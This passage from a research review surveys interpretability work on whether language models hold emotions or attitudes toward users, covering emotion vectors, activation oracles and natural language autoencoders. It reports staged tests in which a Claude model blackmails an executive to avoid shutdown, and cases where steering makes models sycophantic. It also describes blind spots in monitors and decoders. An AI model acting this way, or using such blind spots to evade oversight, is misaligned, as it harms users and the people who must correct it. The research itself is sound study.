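Valence replicates well, but arousal looks less secure. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated despite the matching figure, because the correlation depended on using later layers and all 171 emotions. When van der Ben and colleagues used stories written by Apertus instead, the arousal correlation never rose above 0.21 in either model. Part of what looks like a model's representation of emotional intensity may therefore come from the model that wrote the stories.

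The best layer also varied by model. The valence pattern appeared only in the second half of the network in Apertus, while in Gemma-4-E4B it was strongest in the first half and then largely disappeared. A researcher who used a layer two-thirds of the way through, as Anthropic did, could have missed the pattern in Gemma-4-E4B.

Hollowell also measured how much of the pattern exists before the model does any processing. Gemma's static input vectors, averaged over the same stories, gave a correlation of 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal, so the layers contribute more to arousal. This fits the finding about static word vectors, and Sofroniew and colleagues had expected a simple word-embedding model to recover a similar structure. They treated the geometry as a sanity check, so their main claims don't depend on it.

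Hollowell found that, on natural text, at least 52 per cent of the emotion vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content of their own. Even when a document contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6 per cent of the time. A vector may still pick out the right passage, but the token where it peaks is a poor guide to what caused the peak.

Neither replication included steering or conversations between a user and an assistant. Hollowell surveyed eight recent papers in this area and found that none reproduced the full method. The findings about conversations, which matter most for attitudes, therefore come from a single study that a company ran on its own closed model.

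### What Claude prefers to do

If a model has an attitude toward something, that should affect what it chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities and had Claude choose between every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 comparisons. They summarised the choices as Elo ratings, which chess players use to rank themselves. On the usual scale, the chance that an activity with rating $R_A$ beats one with rating $R_B$ is

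$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Separately, they asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured activation along the emotion vectors on the words describing that activity. The ratings correlated with activation along the "blissful" vector at 0.71 and along the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

A few of the activities concern how other people treat the model, which is as close as this experiment comes to an attitude toward users:

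| Activity | Elo rating | "Hostile" activation |
|---|---|---|
| Being genuinely thanked for helping | 2334 | −0.015 |
| Being criticised for a response it thought was good | 1385 | 0.005 |
| Having a carefully crafted response ignored | 1087 | 0.008 |
| Being treated purely as a tool | 984 | 0.011 |
| Helping someone defraud elderly people | 583 | 0.022 |

Claude ranked thanks far above criticism and neglect, and the "hostile" vector was more active on the descriptions of bad treatment. But the model was only comparing descriptions, so it might rank "being criticised" low and still give its critics excellent help.

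Harmful requests also contribute to the correlation. All eight activities in the "unsafe" category had ratings below 750 and positive "hostile" activations, and Claude is trained to refuse such requests. Among harmless activities, the "hostile" activation sometimes matched the rating poorly. For example, work that the model finds boring had the second-lowest "hostile" activation of all 64 activities, but its rating was only 1159.

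Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect the choices by steering on the words describing half of the activities and leaving the rest unsteered. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual rating scale, an activity that had been winning half of its comparisons would then win 77 per cent of them with "blissful" steering and 15 per cent with "hostile" steering. Across all 35 vectors tested, the earlier correlations predicted the steering effects well (r = 0.85). The model without assistant training gave a similar result (r = 0.87), so the link between emotion vectors and preferences seems to form mostly before Claude's assistant training.

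However, the added vector was half as long as a typical residual-stream vector, which is strong enough that Claude could lose track of what the activity was. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude toward "blissful" at three-fifths of this strength and asked it to describe defrauding elderly people, it called the activity delightful and heartwarming. At full strength, it wrote about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the change in ratings may therefore come from Claude misreading the activity rather than valuing it differently.

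### The emotion of the next few words

In the eight messages where the user's emotion and the reply's should differ, emotion vector readings at the end of the message were almost unrelated to those just before the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues also compared both sets of readings with the vectors' activity over the first twenty tokens of the reply. Readings just before the reply predicted that activity much better (r = 0.87) than readings at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59).

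Other tests showed that the vector for an emotion from earlier in a text can become active again when that emotion becomes relevant. In one test, a user says their marriage has been either really good or really hard lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In late layers, the "happy" vector remained somewhat more active during the shared description if the marriage was going well. The difference was also very clear just before the reply, where Claude had to decide whether to congratulate the user or respond more cautiously. In another test, the text described two people with different emotions and later mentioned each of them again. At a word such as "her", the vector for that person's emotion became active again, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

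Sofroniew and colleagues describe the vectors as "local" because they represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text at a given point. If Claude writes a story about a furious character, the activation of the "angry" vector follows that character's anger and may fall back when the story ends.

A low reading on the "hostile" vector therefore wouldn't rule out an unfavourable disposition toward the rude budget user. Suppose the user's insult did affect Claude's disposition, and the user then politely asks for a soup recipe. The vector's activation could stay low while Claude lists the ingredients and rise again only if the user mentioned the budget.

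### Present speaker and other speaker

To separate the two speakers' emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues generated conversations in which a human and an AI each had a randomly chosen emotion, such as an excited human and a melancholy AI. They then built four sets of vectors, two for the human's emotion and two for the AI's, with one of each pair built from the human's turns and the other from the AI's turns.

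The vectors for the assistant's emotion during its own turns were very similar to those for the human's emotion during the human's turns. The vectors for the assistant's emotion during the human's turns were also very similar to those for the human's emotion during the assistant's turns. But the vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly orthogonal to those for the other speaker's. The same division appeared when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", so neither set is specific to the user or to Claude.

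The vectors built from stories are more like the present-speaker set, so they mainly track the user's emotion during the user's message and Claude's during its reply. A researcher would need the other-speaker vector to find out how Claude represents the user's anger while Claude is replying.

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude's replies to a plain greeting by adding vectors from each set, and the two sets had different effects. The present-speaker "afraid" vector made Claude write as if it were frightened and needed help, while the other-speaker "afraid" vector made it reassure the user that they were safe. The other-speaker "angry" vector made Claude apologise for upsetting the user.

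That suggests the other-speaker vectors include something about how to respond. To explore this, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the present-speaker vectors most similar to each other-speaker vector:

| Other speaker's emotion | Most similar emotions in the present speaker (cosine) |
|---|---|
| Angry | Sorry (0.36), guilty (0.34), docile (0.33) |
| Afraid | Valiant (0.27), paranoid (0.25), vigilant (0.22) |
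| Nervous | Impatient (0.33), grumpy (0.32), irritated (0.30) |
| Loving | Grief-stricken (0.30), heartbroken (0.26), overwhelmed (0.23) |

These pairings are the closest thing in the study to relational valence. They suggest that Claude associates an angry partner with submission more than with retaliation, and a nervous partner with irritation, which could be a problem for anxious users. Across the full set of emotions, the valence of one speaker's emotion was almost unrelated to the valence of the other's (r = 0.07). Arousal was negatively correlated (r = −0.47), with intense emotions in one speaker tending to go with calmer ones in the other.

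The similarities are modest and may come from the generated conversations. The researchers assigned the emotions at random, but Claude may have written natural pairs, such as an angry human and an apologetic assistant, more convincingly than odd ones. They point out that even this would reveal something about Claude's expectations. But how Claude expects conversations to go in general may differ from how it treats a particular user.

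The vectors also don't distinguish an assistant that is angry at the user from one that is angry on the user's behalf, for example about a cruel landlord, because the present speaker is angry in both cases. To find a direction for relational valence, researchers could generate conversations in which both speakers' emotions stay the same and only the target of the anger changes. A probe that could tell these conversations apart, even with new topics and wording, would be much closer to reading an attitude toward the user.

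### The search for a lasting emotion

Since the emotion vectors were local, Sofroniew and colleagues tried to train a probe that would detect a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not it was relevant to the words. They generated texts that began with a description of how a character felt, followed by a conversation or story from that character. In some, the character expressed the emotion. In others, the character hid it or talked about something else. A logistic regression then had to choose among 15 emotions from the activations on the character's turns. On the tenth of the data they had held out, it scored:

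| What the character does | Accuracy (chance is 0.067) |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 0.71 |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 0.76 |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 0.39 |
| Writes a story with a different emotion | 0.76 |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 0.83 |

Sofroniew and colleagues declined to interpret the probe as a detector of lasting emotion, although it did almost six times as well as chance even on neutral topics. When they ran it on natural documents, the activations were very weak, and the passages with the highest scores had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the probe may have learned quirks of the generated texts.

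The held-out texts couldn't have exposed this problem, because they came from the same prompts as the training texts and would share any quirks. Another difficulty is that the opening description states the character's emotion, and every later token can draw on it through attention. A probe could score well by picking up that information even if the model doesn't maintain an emotional state for the character. The score is by far the lowest in the neutral-topic condition, where the conversation itself gives the fewest other clues.

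The failure doesn't rule out a lasting state. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that one could exist in a nonlinear form, which a probe based on a weighted sum would miss. It could also be in the vectors that attention uses to retrieve information from earlier tokens. For each token, the model computes a key, which attention matches against later tokens, and a value, which contains the information passed to them. When Claude replies to the soup request, attention could match the current token with the key of the earlier insult and retrieve its value. The insult could then affect the reply without leaving a trace in the residual stream during the turns in between.

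People's emotions usually last because something in the body or brain keeps them going. Claude can consult the earlier text again for each new token, so Sofroniew and colleagues think persistence may be the wrong test for a transformer. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* instead applies a standard based on animals, in which an emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions all at once. The evidence from Claude shows only that its representations modulate output. The paper also argues that a consistent vector for each emotion is hard to reconcile with neuroscience, where the same human emotion has variable neural signatures. These are good reasons to be careful with the word "emotion". They are weaker reasons to doubt that a model has an attitude in the functional sense, because such an attitude needs only to change how the model treats someone in later turns,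 by whatever mechanism.

Researchers could test the lookup explanation by blocking Claude's attention to a rude message while it answers a new request several neutral turns later. If Claude normally gave rude users worse help than polite ones, and blocking removed the difference, Claude must have been retrieving the rude message. If the difference remained, the later turns must have carried the rude message's effects forward.

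### Unexpressed anger at a rude user

While looking for hidden emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues found vectors that a monitor could easily misread. They generated conversations in which a character feels one emotion but displays another, using every pairing of 15 emotions. From these they built a vector for each hidden emotion, the same way they had built the story vectors.

In natural documents, the vector for hidden anger was active where people who would be expected to be angry said they weren't, or that everything was fine. It had very little in common with the ordinary "angry" vector. Steering toward the corresponding vector for fear made a character whose life was in danger insist that he was afraid of nothing. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore call these "emotion deflection" vectors. In their view, the vectors represent an emotion that the context implies but the speaker doesn't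 express, whether or not the speaker still has it.

They then tested messages that attack the AI, for example by calling it useless or stupid. Claude usually replied calmly. During its replies, the anger-deflection vector was active and the ordinary "angry" vector wasn't. Messages about injustice to other people, such as a scam that cost a grandmother her savings, didn't activate the deflection vector.

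As with the courteous reply to the rude budget user, the result fits equally well with Claude secretly resenting the user and with Claude representing that many people would be angry here but that its reply shouldn't be. Calling the vector "suppressed anger" would therefore go beyond the evidence. Steering toward the deflection vectors also had little or no effect on how often Claude resorted to blackmail in a separate test, whereas steering with the ordinary "angry" vector did affect it. The deflection vectors responded to some strongly positive messages as well as hostile ones, which Sofroniew and colleagues couldn't explain. A monitor built on the anger deflection vector might therefore flag users who praise Claude along with those who insult it.

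### "Loving" and "angry" in replies to users

Sofroniew and colleagues also examined the vectors in more realistic conversations. For each vector, they ranked more than 6,000 test transcripts by its average activity on Claude's turns and examined the top fifty. When a user said that everything was terrible, the "loving" vector was active on the sympathetic parts of the reply. When a user sent confused technical jargon, the "afraid" vector was active while Claude considered whether the person might be unwell, and the "loving" vector rose as Claude planned a patient answer. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such patterns occur.

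The "angry" vector was active when a user asked for ways to keep young, low-income players spending money in a mobile game. It stayed active as Claude listed the harms in its reasoning, but its activation had fallen considerably by the time Claude offered other help. This is the study's closest example of hostility toward a user, but the anger could equally be about the plan or its effects on the players.

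Training Claude as an assistant changed how active these vectors generally are. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude with its base version just before replies to neutral and emotionally difficult prompts. "Brooding" rose most, "loving" rose slightly, "angry" barely changed, "hostile" fell slightly, and "spiteful" fell most. The shifts on neutral and difficult prompts were closely correlated (r = 0.90), so most of the change is in Claude's general manner. That differs from an attitude toward one user, which would have to depend on something about that user.

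More warmth may not always be good for users, since the "loving" vector was also active in replies that were too supportive. One user believed that a dead grandfather was communicating by flickering the lights. The vector was most active while Claude acknowledged the comfort this belief gave, and less active while Claude gently explained that brains are good at finding patterns.

Steering confirmed the connection. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic on tests where it should have pushed back. Subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. The "angry", "desperate" and "afraid" vectors also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy. Sofroniew and colleagues give the example of a user who believes their own paintings predict disasters. Without steering, Claude politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test. With the "loving" vector added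 at 0.1 times the typical length of the activations, it encouraged the belief and called it a gift. Subtracting the same amount produced a blunter but still sensible answer. Subtracting "calm" instead made Claude swear at the user and demand that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

The effects of steering on hostile actions were just as hard to predict from whether the emotion was positive or negative. In a staged test, an unreleased version of Claude plays an email assistant and discovers that the executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. It blackmailed the executive 22 per cent of the time without steering, and 72 per cent of the time when the researchers added "desperate" at a strength of 0.05. Adding the same amount of "calm" reduced the rate to zero. A little "angry" steering increased blackmail, but stronger steering made Claude expose the affair to the whole company,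 which destroyed its leverage. Steering toward "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common.

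## Trained decoders asked about tone, persona and sycophancy

To use an emotion vector, researchers must choose the emotion beforehand. A trained decoder accepts any question, so a researcher could ask it how the assistant regards the rude budget user, and it would give a fluent answer. Researchers have come closest to this by asking decoders about an assistant's tone, its persona, and whether it is giving in to the user's opinion. Decoders sometimes answer these questions correctly, but no decoder clearly outperformed a linear probe when researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples.

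### Manners assigned by an instruction

The LatentQA training data contains many questions about manner, but Pan and colleagues took all the answers from the instructions they gave the target model. They call the dataset "pseudo-labeled", and nobody checked what the model's activations represented.

A decoder trained this way learns to identify the manner a model was told to adopt. If a system prompt tells the model to be curt and the decoder answers "curt", the decoder may have detected traces of the instruction rather than of curtness itself. A model that turned curt because a user insulted it would have no such instruction. The decoder would work in that case only if spontaneous and instructed curtness produce similar activations, which this training can't establish.

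The hidden-persona test has the same limit, because even a perfect score would show only that a decoder can name a role someone had assigned. Pan and colleagues used 25 easy and 25 hard personas. They compared their decoder with GPT-4, which can read only the conversation, so this comparison tests whether the activations add anything to the words. They also compared it with SelfIE, an earlier method that inserts activations into a model with no extra training, so this comparison tests whether the training helps.

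Some evidence suggests that decoders can detect a manner the model wasn't instructed to adopt. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues steered a model very slightly along a "pirate" direction and asked it about its day. The reply hardly changed, and a language model that read it detected nothing unusual. The activation oracle described the steered model as "cheerful and mischievous" and as thinking about the sea. It couldn't have produced this answer by reconstructing the text, because the text gave no sign of a pirate.

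But the researchers had added that signal themselves, and the oracle's training data includes personas of this kind. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that oracles may do well on specially fine-tuned models for a similar reason, since narrow fine-tuning can act like adding a strong constant vector. A model's reaction to one insult may produce a much weaker signal.

### A dispute over sycophancy

Jakkli and colleagues also tested whether oracles could detect sycophancy in Qwen3-32B. They found about 200 forum posts on personal conflicts where hinting at the user's view reliably changed the model's verdict. From these they built a test set of ten prompts with the hint and ten without. In the hinted cases, the model's written reasoning justified the new verdict and never mentioned the user's preference. The researchers gave the oracle activations from various points in the conversation and asked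 questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?"

At most points, the oracle's answers contained little signal. With activations from the whole reply, its AUC was 0.60, and the study's summary gives around 0.55. A probe trained on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers scored it on its own training examples, so that figure is probably too high.

The oracle's answers to open questions were no more useful. Of its answers about 33 passages of reasoning, 49 per cent were too generic to be informative, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". Others were made up, including one that described the target as considering how many eggs two hens had laid when it was working out how many ice cubes would be left in a frying pan.

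Anyone who reads the ice-cube problem can see that the hens are invented. An invented answer like "The assistant is being patient with the user" would be much harder to catch, because it fits almost any polite reply. The oracle is also built from a chatbot, so it might describe any assistant as patient, whatever the activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a later version of the study, recommends asking the oracle the same question without activations, a check that would help here.

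Bauer and colleagues replied that the poor results on sycophancy came largely from the way the oracle answers yes-or-no questions. On a sycophancy task of their own, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, but an AUC of 0.83. Oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question, yet the probability they give to "Yes" can still be higher for sycophantic replies. A small invented example shows how both scores can be true:

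| Reply | Probability of "Yes" | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic 1 | 0.40 | No |
| Sycophantic 2 | 0.30 | No |
| Sycophantic 3 | 0.15 | No |
| Independent 1 | 0.20 | No |
| Independent 2 | 0.10 | No |
| Independent 3 | 0.05 | No |

The oracle answers "No" for all six replies and is right about three, an accuracy of 0.50. In eight of the nine possible pairs of a sycophantic and an independent reply, it gives the sycophantic one a higher probability of "Yes", so the AUC is 0.89. Counting any probability above 0.25 as a "Yes" would make five of the six answers correct, but choosing that threshold requires labelled examples, which someone asking an unfamiliar question won't have.

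This explanation doesn't fully resolve the dispute, because Jakkli and colleagues had already reported AUCs. If they calculated the AUCs from the written answers, identical "No"s would tie every pair and give an AUC of 0.5, so the explanation would still apply. If they used the probabilities, the difference must come from something else, such as the prompts or the tokens. Their test was also small. If each of the twenty prompts contributed one reply, an AUC of 0.60 would have a standard error of about 0.13, which makes it compatible with both guessing and 0.83.

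### Telling deference from uncertainty

Whether 0.83 is impressive depends on what simpler methods can achieve. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (2026), Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built a sycophancy test from the same kind of forum post and ran several methods on it. They asked a model whether the post's writer was in the wrong, 50 times neutrally and 50 times after the user had stated a view. They then calculated

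$$\text{switch rate} = P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{user states a view}) - P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{neutral question})$$

If the model takes the user's side in 5 of the 50 neutral runs and in 35 of the 50 others, the switch rate is 0.70 − 0.10, or 60 percentage points. The sycophantic replies came from posts with a rate above 30 points where the model rarely took the user's side when asked neutrally. The rest came from posts with a rate below 5 points. A label based on a single pair of runs would be unreliable, because the model's verdict can change by chance.

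Each method then had to classify individual replies. Ivanova and colleagues scored each method by multiplying the share of sycophantic replies it identified by the share of other replies it correctly labelled as not sycophantic, with a correction for cases where the model would have agreed anyway. Guessing scores 0.25, and getting 90 per cent of each group right scores 0.81. A linear probe scored 0.81. GPT-5.2, which read only the written reasoning and a few labelled examples, scored 0.83, so the activations gave no advantage over the text.

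Neither result held up when the question changed to whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic. The probes and the language-model monitors fell to about chance, while a word-counting classifier lost the least. AUCs fell less, so the methods could still partly rank the replies, but the thresholds set on the forum posts no longer worked.

Ivanova and colleagues also found that the model was generally less certain in the sycophantic cases. A baseline that measured only this uncertainty reached an AUC of 0.83, the same as the oracle's in Bauer and colleagues' test, which also used these forum posts. An oracle could therefore do well by detecting that the model is unsure, whether or not it is giving in to the user. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a later account of the same nine tasks, reports that human reviewers often did no better than chance.

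Another task tests how a model reacts to a user's treatment of it. A note offers Gemma 3 27B a command to delete itself if it gets frustrated, and the user then keeps telling it that its answer is wrong. Gemma becomes more and more apologetic, calls itself broken, and often uses the command. With a fixed threshold for each method, linear probes predicted whether Gemma would use the command on the next turn much better than text-based methods did. But the probes' AUCs were similar to those of language models that read the conversation and gave a confidence score, so the text contained much of the signal. Gemma's distress was about its own failure, and nobody measured how it regarded the user.

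### What better training changed

Bauer and colleagues' new training raised the oracle's score on a benchmark of eleven tasks, including sycophancy and hidden personas. The oracle's score for avoiding hallucinations also rose from 69 to 85 per cent, and its answers became more specific. Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in capability as marginal and those in ease of use as substantial.

They then trained oracles specifically on Ivanova and colleagues' tasks. These oracles consistently matched linear probes but never did significantly better, possibly because the probes already extract most of what the activations contain about those labels. If so, a decoder is worth the extra resources only when the question is open-ended or has no labelled examples.

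Bauer and colleagues also mention a more worrying early trial, in which a model trained on the same questions but given the preceding text instead of the activations did about as well as the oracle. They aren't confident enough in this result to treat it as strong evidence. If it holds, an oracle could still help researchers find where a model stores some information, but it would be no better at monitoring conversations than a model trained to read the text.

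Most of the new training data comes from reasoning about maths, and none of it trains the oracle to describe one party's attitude towards the other in a conversation.

### Descriptions that need no labels

Natural language autoencoders avoid the problem of labels by learning from the activations alone. They were developed by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and consist of two modified copies of the target model. The first, the describer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a short description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces a vector $R(z)$, which should be as close to the original activation as possible. Training reduces the average error

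$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The describer gets a higher reward when its text leads to a better reconstruction, and the reconstructor learns from the same error by ordinary regression. Researchers report how well the pair does as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

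This objective does not require the description to be readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the describer produced nonsense. They therefore first trained both copies on Claude-written summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and later penalised the describer for drifting too far from that style. So the descriptions start as summaries of the text and may stay close to it.

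The trained describer mentioned user traits such as gender and occupation when the conversation contained clues to them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on the same tests. In a more informative case study, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to a user whose first language was really Russian, long before the reply and before any plausible clue in the message. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

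In this case, a decoder revealed an assumption about the user without being asked about it, and the training data supported the decoder's reading. But the assumption concerned a matter of fact and came from faulty training data, so the researchers could look for its cause there, which they couldn't do for a dislike that arose during a single conversation.

Another description sounds more like an attitude. In a staged test where Claude can blackmail an engineer to avoid being retired, Opus 4.6 did not, and its written reasoning never suggested that the situation was a test. But the description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To check such descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with real use, steered the model toward and away from awareness of being tested, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic.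 Signs of test awareness in the descriptions rose and fell as expected. These results support the "constructed scenario" part of the description, but none of the checks tested whether Claude represents someone as trying to manipulate it.

The descriptions also contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the text and found that general themes were right more often than specifics, and that claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check these claims against the text, but they had no such record for claims about the model's own processing, including its attitude toward a user.

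### Traits and influences that the text leaves unstated

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions contain information that the target model can't report itself. They used posts by bloggers of different ages, prose from different historical periods, and English essays by writers with nine native languages, and removed texts that gave the answer away. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify each attribute, using 32 wordings of the question. With almost every wording, it did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text.

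The activations therefore contained useful information that Qwen3-8B didn't report when asked directly, much as Deas and McKeown's models were poor at describing their impressions of "me". But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the clues were in the writing and a stronger reader could use them. An autoencoder would be more valuable if it found something that no reader could infer from the text.

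Sycophancy could be such a case, because calling a reply sycophantic is a claim about what the model would have said otherwise. Bazzani and Mossing tested a simplified version. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a square marking the correct option, followed by one with the square on a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to see whether it had caused the error. A language model was then given a description of the activation at the square and had to work out whether the square had caused the error.

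Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and changes to the autoencoder that helped on most other tests didn't help here. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found a different problem in a similar test on two models. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether a hint had caused an answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little of this information. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* (jaisood) likewise concludes that the descriptions can mention an influence on the model but don't show whether it changed the outcome.

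The two explanations may hold for different models and prompts, and they call for different remedies. If the information is missing from the activations, researchers need to run the model again without the hint. If it is there but the describer leaves it out, a probe can recover it.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, describes a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can allow an accurate reconstruction and still be wrong about what the activation does. In their example, the first part of a description links a state to apologetic vocabulary, and the second part interprets that state as a decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the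 first part, in which case the second could be true, false or absent without affecting the score.

The same could happen with the rude budget user. A describer might write "reply to an insulting complaint about a budget; the assistant is hiding its irritation" or "reply to an insulting complaint about a budget; the assistant is staying patient". In both descriptions, the first half identifies the activation, and only the second half is about Claude's attitude.

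Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the explanatory words matter. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that it would be rewarded for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalised, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered in a random direction. Šekrst and Geld accept that changing a word can change the reconstruction, but reply that a description is scored on how close its reconstructed vector is to the original, so a false explanation that produces a nearby vector scores as well as a true one.

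This problem is more serious for attitudes when the alternatives have similar activations. If irritation and patience have clearly different activations, a description that names the wrong one should increase the reconstruction error. Descriptions are least reliable in closer cases, such as telling a model that is hiding irritation from one that is merely aware that others would be irritated, and these are the cases where readers would most want help. The activations for those two could look very similar, as the anger-deflection vector showed.

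Denamganaï tested the general problem on about 95 conversations per target model, writing a true account of each conversation and rival accounts that changed one or two claims. Monitors then had to pick out the true account. Each monitor's score was the share of the gap it closed between a baseline with mismatched evidence and a perfect score, much like Garg's measure for probes. Monitors with access to Qwen2.5-7B's descriptions or activations closed 58 to 74 per cent of the gap when they only had to identify the right conversation. When a language model had to reject the close rivals using the descriptions, it closed 12 per cent for Qwen and about 25 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. Using the transcripts, it closed 92 to 100 per cent.

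An activation oracle's answer did little better than the descriptions, at 19 per cent. However, Denamganaï asked the oracle one general question without showing it the rival accounts, and a specific question might have produced a more useful answer. "The assistant resents the user" and "the assistant is concerned about the user" are close rivals in this sense, and there is no transcript to show which is true.

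### Blind spots that come from training

Training can also teach a decoder to overlook a particular property. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* measured this with models that each hid one of five secret words. For models trained only on the guessing game and willing to give hints, recovery of the exact word depended on which model had supplied the oracle's training activations:

| Oracle trained on | Secret word recovered |
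|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

The blind spot was specific to one word. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. When models were trained to refuse all requests for the word, the word was harder to recover with every oracle, and the differences were smaller.

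Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same effect for behaviours in small models that had either a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. An oracle trained on a model with the food preference rarely detected that preference, even in models that had acquired it through a different kind of training. An oracle trained on a model with the submarine fixation detected the food preference about as well as an oracle trained on an ordinary model. The submarine oracle rarely detected the submarine fixation, but the food oracle detected it about as well as the ordinary oracle did.

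Their explanation starts by splitting the activation for a text $x$ into an average and a part specific to that text:

$$h(x) = \bar{h} + \delta(x)$$

All the training questions are about the text, so the oracle learns to use $\delta(x)$ and ignore $\bar{h}$. If a model's activations always encode a preference for Italian food, the oracle learns to ignore that too. It can detect such a preference only if the activations used in training lacked it.

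This would make an assistant's general attitude toward users very hard to detect. If a chatbot is slightly condescending to everyone, an oracle trained on that chatbot would learn to treat condescension as normal. Researchers could train the oracle on an earlier version of the model, but Fornasiere and colleagues point out that some behaviours develop gradually or during the first stage of training, which leaves no unaffected version to use. Dislike of one user should be easier to detect, because it would be absent from most of the training conversations.

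The subject of the conversation may also matter. When Fornasiere and colleagues gave the secret-word models prompts unrelated to the word, none of their oracles could recover it. The food and submarine quirks did show up on ordinary prompts, so some traits are detectable whatever the topic. It is unclear whether a dislike of the budget user would still be detectable once the conversation had moved on to soup.

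### No direct test of attitude toward the user

None of these studies tests whether a decoder can read a model's attitude toward the person it is talking to. The closest work is Choi and colleagues' decoder, which Karvonen and colleagues cite as an example of a decoder trained for one narrow purpose, in this case describing a model's beliefs about a user. The sycophancy tests are also related because they concern how a model responds to a user's opinion, but a model can give in to a user or contradict them whether it represents them as hostile or as a friend.

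Researchers could already ask existing oracles whether an assistant was irritated with a user, but a single answer would be weak evidence, because an oracle that tends to answer "No" would do so whether or not the assistant was irritated. Comparing the probability of "Yes" between conversations with rude and polite users would correct for this tendency. The oracle could still be responding to the rudeness in the text, so its activations would have to come from a later passage with identical wording in both conversations. Bauer and colleagues' benchmark already includes a test of this kind, in which the oracle is given activations from the same tokens after different contexts, and their improved oracle did substantially better on it than the original. They haven't used the test to compare how a model regards two different users.

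## Experiments that induce a state and watch choices and self-reports

Researchers have no ground truth for a model's attitude toward a user, but they can induce a known internal state, for example by adding a negative direction to the model's activations, and check whether its later choices and self-reports match. In the most careful of these experiments, induced states changed models' choices, but the models almost never reported them.

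### A hidden state and a choice between two zones

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, built a direction from 448 short first-person passages, half about positive states such as relief and half about negative ones such as dread. They subtracted the average activation for the negative passages from the average for the positive ones, then removed the main directions along which neutral text varies, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did for their emotion vectors.

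Each session uses two meaningless labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The model hears six times that it is in each zone, and each time writes a few sentences about its experience there. The researchers steer the model during the turns about one zone and leave the other turns alone. They then switch the steering off and ask in which zone the model would like to continue. Its preference is the margin

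$$m = \log p_S - \log p_U$$

where $p_S$ is the probability it gives to the name of the steered zone and $p_U$ the probability it gives to the other.

Positive steering made the model favour the steered zone, and negative steering made it favour the other. But a negatively steered model also described its zone as "downright terrifying", and anyone reading that would choose the other zone. Berg and Kaiser therefore needed a version in which the text gave no hint about which zone to choose.

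They used the fact that a model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a store called the KV cache, and consults this store when it writes its next token. In the fixed-text version, the model writes about both zones with no steering at all. The researchers then run the finished text through the model twice, once with steering on the passages about one zone and once without. The visible tokens are identical, steering is off when the model chooses, and only the cache differs. The effect of the hidden state is

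$$\Delta m = m(\text{steered cache}) - m(\text{unsteered cache})$$

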